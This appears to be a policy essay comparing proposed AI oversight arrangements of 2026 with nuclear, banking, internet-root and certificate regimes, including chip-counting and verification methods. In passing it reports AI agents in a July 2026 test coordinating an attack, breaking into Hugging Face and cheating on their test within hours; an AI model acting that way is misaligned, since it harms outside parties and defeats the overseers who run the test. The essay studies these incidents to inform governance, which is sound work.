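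In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This may be the most useful part of the plan, because a good testing method helps a rival be careful without revealing how far ahead anyone is. In Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race, teams that learn how capable their rivals are can become more reckless.

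### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general account, in which Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (both accounts in Rediff, 2026).

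VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, including any large conventional attack, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define what counts as a major action and how much a person must do, since an officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds is only nominally involved in the decision.

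Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two policies are consistent if Washington wants both to stay ahead and to avoid accidents. Beijing may see them as an attempt to preserve an American lead, as Moscow saw the Baruch plan in 1946.

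The presidents left Shenzhen before the November session of the AI dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still urging them to use the session to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a sensible next subject, because a shared minimum would let each government ask more of its own companies without fearing that the other country's companies would skip the work.

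### The White House accord and the evaluators inside

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

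In banking, national supervisors turn the Financial Stability Board's voluntary standards into binding rules, but the accord has no equivalent step. A company that dismissed its auditor would embarrass itself and annoy the president. That may be enough to deter companies for as long as he cares about the subject.

Two weeks earlier, two of the signatories had promised more. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment.

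The main weakness of the METR review was that it began after the damage was done. Embedded evaluators could address this, since someone already at OpenAI in May would have had about two months to notice what the agents were doing. But OpenAI's staff had warning signs too, and the company did not act on all of them. Without the power to stop a test, or at least to tell a regulator about it, an evaluator might only have added another warning that nobody followed up.

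American bank supervisors station examiners at the largest banks, and the banks can't remove them. An AI company that invites an evaluator can end the invitation, decide which systems the evaluator sees and ask the evaluator to keep the results secret. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also come to see its problems as its managers do. Rotating evaluators and letting an outside body appoint them would help with both difficulties.

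By late November 2026 the four arrangements stood like this:

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can stop a project | What follows a refusal | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Independent evaluators would see enough to judge risks | Nobody named | Nothing specified | 20 countries and the European Commission had signed |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Each government sees what the other reports | Neither | Nothing specified | One session in September, another planned for 27 November |
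| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee check internal controls | The company | No legal penalty | Six companies had signed, and Trump had named Clayton |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | The company breaks its own pledge | Both companies had made the pledge |

These four attempts offer outside verification or common standards, and most have been promised but not yet carried out. None is joint control, because no outsider has a veto. The METR review, which three people did in six days, produced more published evidence about a frontier company's conduct than any of the four.

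### Why the main powers disagree

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he had said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He reasons that because the United States leads, any common limit would hold it back more than its rivals. He accepts that AI has dangers, and told the same Shenzhen audience that "we have to be careful". His government proposed to manage the risk through voluntary accords and direct talks with China, both of which the United States can leave.

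This position is stronger than its critics admit if an international agency would be slow, or would show China how American models work. It is weaker on accidents, because an American lead does nothing to prevent another test from going wrong, as one did in July when agents damaged an American company. Some in Congress want much more. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves.

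China says the UN should have the central role. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this on 28 September and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. Yet China did not sign an appeal that asked UN members for a new institution. It may prefer its own proposal for an organisation in Shanghai, or dislike the appeal's demand for independent evaluators with real access to companies. China also risks little by supporting a UN body if it expects the United States to block it.

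Other countries have reason to fear an arrangement made by the United States and China alone. If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as a serious incident, everyone else will have to live with their definition, and might not hear about incidents that both prefer to keep quiet. The September appeal therefore calls for shared incident reports and for access to evaluation in every region. Its signatories include Australia, which had to wait for news of its own Medicare portal. Smaller states made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they had something to trade because many of them could have tried to build a bomb, whereas few could build a frontier model.

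Britain did not sign, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its governments created the Financial Stability Board after losing a great deal of money in the 2008 crisis. The incidents of 2026 were alarming but cost far less.

Scientists disagree about how urgent this is. About 400 of them signed a public letter of concern about AI in October 2026. But Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who formerly led research at Meta, calls large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, an agency to control superintelligence would have nothing to inspect for many years, and rules written now could protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. His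 argument has little bearing on incident reports or outside investigators, however, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence.

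## What the cases share, and where the comparison with AI fails

No outsider could veto what the leading AI companies did in 2026. People who want to change that usually take an older regime as their model, most often nuclear inspections. The table compares these older regimes with the two AI cases.

| Case | Form of governance | What it covers | Who can check | Who can block | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
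| American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Monopoly, with joint control proposed | Atomic bombs | No rival government | The United States | Talks collapsed and the Soviet Union built a bomb |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Outside verification, with five recognised weapon states | Nuclear material in the other member states | IAEA inspectors | The Security Council, unless one of the five vetoes | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme; North Korea left and tested a bomb |
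| Urenco | Joint control | Centrifuge designs, exports and plant sites | The three governments and nuclear inspectors | Any of the three governments | A subcontractor's employee took designs to Pakistan |
| Large banks | Common standards | The capital of 29 banks | National supervisors | National supervisors | Credit Suisse needed a state-backed sale |
| Internet root | Joint control of the root key, with outside groups overseeing ICANN | The list of top-level domains and the key that protects it | Auditors, and anyone who compares published versions | ICANN or Verisign | No major failure since 2016, but Verisign can sign the list without the volunteers |
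| Web certificates | Separate possession under common standards | The power to vouch for websites | Anyone who reads the public logs | Any of four browser makers | DigiNotar's false certificates exposed people in Iran to spying |
| One AI project under several governments | Joint control, proposed only | Model weights | Member governments | In Forethought's plan, the United States or any four other founders | Nobody has built it |
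| AI oversight in 2026 | Outside verification and common standards, mostly promised | Frontier models | Evaluators whom companies invite | The company itself | Too new to judge |

### Why some arrangements held

The arrangements that worked gave people something to measure or observe. Inspectors weigh plutonium, supervisors compare a bank's equity with its assets, and a domain owner can check a log for false certificates. Nuclear tests are even easier to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of about 300 stations that pick up shock waves and airborne particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Urenco's committee, by contrast, could control shipments of machines and uranium but lost a set of drawings.

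The parties also had something to lose by breaking the rules. A country that left the shared internet root would cut its own websites off from much of the world, and a bank that ignored capital standards could lose its foreign licences. The prospect of such losses did not stop North Korea, whose rulers evidently thought a bomb was worth more than anything the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them.

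Someone also has to be able to punish an offender who objects. Browser makers could punish eMudhra within hours, but enforcing arms control is harder. Baker recounts that 26 years after a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came into force, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden one. American monitoring had apparently worked, but the United States responded by leaving the treaty, which freed Russia from it too.

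Baker finds that the strongest verification system in each of three families of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems had several. But few states tested the strongest systems. He counts seven states that pursued a bomb while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only Iran did so under the stricter Additional Protocol. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after Baker wrote, but Iran had already stopped applying the protocol.

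Governments and companies often tightened the rules only after a disaster or a near miss, such as Iraq's secret programme, the 2008 financial crisis or the DigiNotar breach. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, thinks lasting AI governance may likewise emerge only in response to a crisis. Waiting for a crisis would be a poor plan if the first one were irreversible. Baker's history suggests setting up even a weak inspection system beforehand, because an existing system can be improved much faster than governments can negotiate a new one. After 1991 the IAEA found that its agreements already allowed environmental sampling, and it began using that power. Changes that needed each country's ratification took years longer.

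### Three kinds of problem

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that arms races, bank runs and overused commons share a structure in which each party gains by defecting, though all would do better by cooperating. It also offers an index on which governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than controlling nuclear weapons. The working paper is preliminary, and the ranking depends on how one rates the severity of each condition. Treating the cases as one problem also hides differences that matter when choosing a remedy.

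Nuclear rules restrain rivals who gain by cheating. Suppose two rivals each get 3 points if both respect a limit. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each rival therefore gains one point by cheating, whatever the other does. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and the penalty is 3 points, a cheat loses 1.5 points on average, which is more than the gain. If either the detection rate or the penalty falls by half, the average loss is only 0.75 points, and cheating is worthwhile again.

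Bank rules stop firms from passing their losses to others, which a firm can do even if it has no rivals. For example, a bank with $5 billion of equity might consider a bet with a 90% chance of earning $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $20 billion. The bet loses $1.1 billion on average, but shareholders can lose only their $5 billion, so for them it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = $0.4 billion. They would refuse the bet if the bank had more than $9 billion of equity.

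The rules for the internet's root coordinate parties who all want one working network. If each party gets 3 points from a single network and 1 from a fragment, nobody gains by leaving. The parties argue about who should be in charge, but ICANN needs no inspectors or fines to keep countries connected. Certificate authorities are a mixed case. A careless one harms other companies' customers, much as a reckless bank does, so browser makers need to be able to penalize it.

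AI raises all of these problems, but for different groups. The United States and China are like nuclear rivals if each believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. An AI company and the public are more like a bank and its creditors, because the company takes risks that can harm others. OpenAI's test in July 2026 led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Countries without frontier developers resemble Lehman Brothers' foreign customers, who bore losses from a firm their own supervisors did not control. Almost everyone would benefit from a common format for incident reports and a recognised way to tell another government that an attack came from a failed test.

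The bank problem has the best evidence today, because companies have already harmed outsiders. It also needs no treaty, since a government can regulate its own companies. Chatham House points out that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate at home. Fear of China complicates domestic regulation, because a rule that slows American companies can look like a concession to a rival. Still, governments don't need to solve the harder problem of reaching a nuclear-style agreement before they require incident reports or outside audits.

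### One terabyte and eight kilograms

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it in about 2.2 hours.

The 8 kg of plutonium in a significant quantity has to come from a reactor. Used power-reactor fuel is only about 1% plutonium, so a state would have to process roughly 800 kg of intensely radioactive fuel in a large, shielded plant. It would have to repeat that work for every further 8 kg, whereas copying an AI model's weights requires only another drive.

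Ordinary accounting also can't detect copying, because it looks for missing material and a model's owner still has the model no matter how many copies others make. A state can hand over its plutonium, but a company can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

Khan's centrifuge drawings are therefore a closer parallel than plutonium. But to use them, Pakistan had to build and run a large enrichment plant. A thief with the terabyte of weights would need far less. Two standard servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, could hold and run the model, because each of these widely used AI chips has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the owner publishes the weights, nobody has to steal them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws the same contrast between nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and released models, which spread cheaply.

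### Counting chips instead

The best reply is that inspectors should count chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares computing power with uranium. Enriching uranium and training a model both require large investments, and both have safe and harmful uses. The quality of both inputs can also be measured numerically, using metrics such as uranium's enrichment level or a chip's operations per watt.

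Chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. It may matter more in the long run that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing a given AI ability needs, whereas physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

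Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, is cautiously optimistic about inspecting AI chips. He expects inspectors to meet resistance over secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent, but argues that nuclear inspectors overcame similar resistance. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and under New START, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design. His optimism depends on governments first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. The privacy condition is crucial because, according to Chatham House, China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

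Engineers had met only part of that condition by 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that most of those closest to ready help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are still in research and development. They include meters on chips, hardware off-switches and "proof of training", which would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing its secrets.

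A chip's location looks easier to check. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the response but can't make it arrive sooner. The paper stresses that such checks detect violations and do not enforce the rules on their own, though using them for export controls would be useful practice for a treaty.

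Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a training run to check whether the results match the developer's records. If 5% of the pieces were false, rerunning 50 pieces would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one false one. But this works only for chips that the developer has declared. Nuclear inspections had the same weakness, which let Iraq hide a programme from inspectors.

### Finding hidden chips

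Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for.

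Satellites can find most large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach these limits if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

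| H100 chips | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | Large water-cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | 792 years |

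Inspectors could enforce the loosest limit with some confidence, because breaking it within a year would take a huge site. The strictest limit would be much harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. Both estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Efficiency gains make the search harder every year. Suppose the computing needed for a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds annually. A job that takes 10,000 chips one month to finish could then be done in the same time by 1,000 chips after about two years and 100 after about four. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly lower the limit, using tests that show when models reach the same ability with less computing. That would keep the rule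 up to date but force inspectors to look for smaller and smaller sites.

Open models create a further gap because anyone can start from published weights instead of training a model from scratch. One treaty proposal would therefore ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. At the speed assumed in the table, 100 chips in a container could reach that limit in 29 days.

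Counting chips could still make a treaty limiting the largest training runs workable for some years. Governments could use the time to improve their defences and inspection methods, but they shouldn't expect the same limit to work indefinitely.

### Speed, ownership and civil use

OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on their test within hours, while nuclear inspectors work to goals of a month or more. Makrehchi concludes that AI governance must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. The certificate system shows that enforcement can be fast when the means are already in place. Mozilla could act quickly against eMudhra because Firefox could already receive lists of blocked certificates. An AI company can similarly switch off a model on its own servers, but no one can do that to a copy on servers they don't control.

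AI is privately owned, unlike the atomic bomb, which governments built and kept. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked by 2022. Private ownership need not prevent control, since governments closely supervise private banks. The bigger obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

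AI's civilian uses make it hard to separate safe work from dangerous work. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a weapon, but a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker. Limits on AI would also affect far more businesses than limits on plutonium do.

Aviation may be a better guide here, because people used the same technology for trade and bombing. *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses plans from the 1930s and 1940s to put air power under international control. Many were really plans to fly a particular country's aircraft under an international flag. The plans failed, as the one for atomic energy did, but countries accepted more modest oversight of civil aviation. States may likewise be willing to accept safety rules for AI long before they would give up ownership of it.

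People also disagree about which AI harms they are trying to prevent, whereas everyone could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but these range from privacy violations to security failures, so the count is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Agreement about the danger would help but wouldn't be enough, since Washington and Moscow both understood the bomb in 1946 and still could not agree on how to control it.

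### Systems that act on their own

The older regimes assume that the thing they control, such as plutonium, does nothing until people use it. That assumption doesn't hold for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack in July 2026.

This weakens joint control in particular. A threshold rule protects against a dishonest or careless minority, but honest keyholders may all approve a model whose behaviour none of them understands. They may also rely on the same AI to review a request, and a fault in that AI could then mislead them all.

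### Could several parties guard the weights?

ICANN's volunteers can guard the root key because a security module uses it only a few times a year, without exposing it. A popular AI model runs constantly on many chips, so a group of people can't approve every answer, and the model's weights have to be in the chips' memory while it runs.

A threshold rule would better suit rare decisions, such as publishing the weights, moving them to another site or starting a very large training run. Because the weights are large, limiting outgoing data would slow theft. If the machines holding a one-terabyte model could send only one megabit per second without approval from three of five parties, a thief would need about three months to copy it. That limit could work for a research model with a few users, but a service with millions of customers sends far more data than that in ordinary answers.

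Chip licences come closer to the root-key arrangement. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes "offline licensing", under which a chip needs a valid licence to run. If each licence lasted 90 days and needed signatures from three of five governments, officials could hold a signing ceremony four times a year, as ICANN does. A government that seized a data centre could run its chips only until their licences expired.

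This would protect against seizure better than against theft, because a thief could run stolen weights on older chips that need no licence. It would also create a single point of failure, since a failed ceremony could shut down the hospitals and companies that depend on the chips. ICANN avoids a similar shutdown by letting staff drill open the volunteers' boxes, but an equivalent exception for AI chips would let the host country bypass its partners. The hardware also isn't ready, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists licensing built into chips as a priority for research investment.

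Rivals might also hesitate to share technology like permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Hatz, Ding (2024) studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Ding applies this finding to proposals for an AI version of the locks.

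### Could AI companies hold a buffer?

AI companies could in principle hold capital against accidents, as banks do against losses. Suppose an AI company with $50 billion of equity is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $0.5 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The release is profitable for them if they expect it to earn more than $0.5 billion. A buffer big enough to change their decision could exceed the value of the company. Money also would not bring back people who died or retrieve copied model weights.

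Compulsory insurance could still cover smaller harms, such as the cost of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Hatz's review includes a proposal to borrow from nuclear liability law. That law makes the plant operator responsible for an accident, often limits how much it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A limit makes insurance affordable, but once the damage exceeds it, the operator again has no financial reason to prevent more.

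The surcharge for large banks offers a more useful idea, which is to make the requirement grow with the harm a failure would cause. For AI, the reserve could be safety measures instead of money. A more dangerous model would need stronger containment and more outside testing, even if its developer had a good record. Regulators could also set limits well below the level they consider dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because tests of AI abilities are imprecise. But AI regulators have no common unit for comparing a model's danger with the strength of its containment, whereas bank supervisors can express both losses and reserves in dollars.

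### Hatz's review and the critics of the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The critics she cites reject the analogy because a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Many of the studies in her review also cast doubt on whether an "IAEA for AI" could simply copy the original, partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

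Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. Nuclear history provides concepts for analysing rivalry, such as deterrence and stability. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy. The differences can also be informative. If a nuclear policy worked because plutonium is scarce and detectable, an AI policy would need a substitute for that scarcity and detectability.

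Her argument about differences is convincing, and the contrast between a terabyte of data and 8 kg of plutonium illustrates it well. Her point about ambitious proposals is weaker, because the Baruch plan shows that governments can discuss a radical idea, not that they will adopt it. The same history also inspires calls for an AI Manhattan Project. Her selection of studies also favours the analogy. She left out works that discussed it without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, which may have excluded some of the people who think the comparison isn't worth making.

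Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Baruch plan failed because Moscow saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. This lesson doesn't depend on chips being similar to uranium. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint. Better chip meters would make such an agreement easier to check, but they wouldn't give a country that expects to win the race a reason to sign it.
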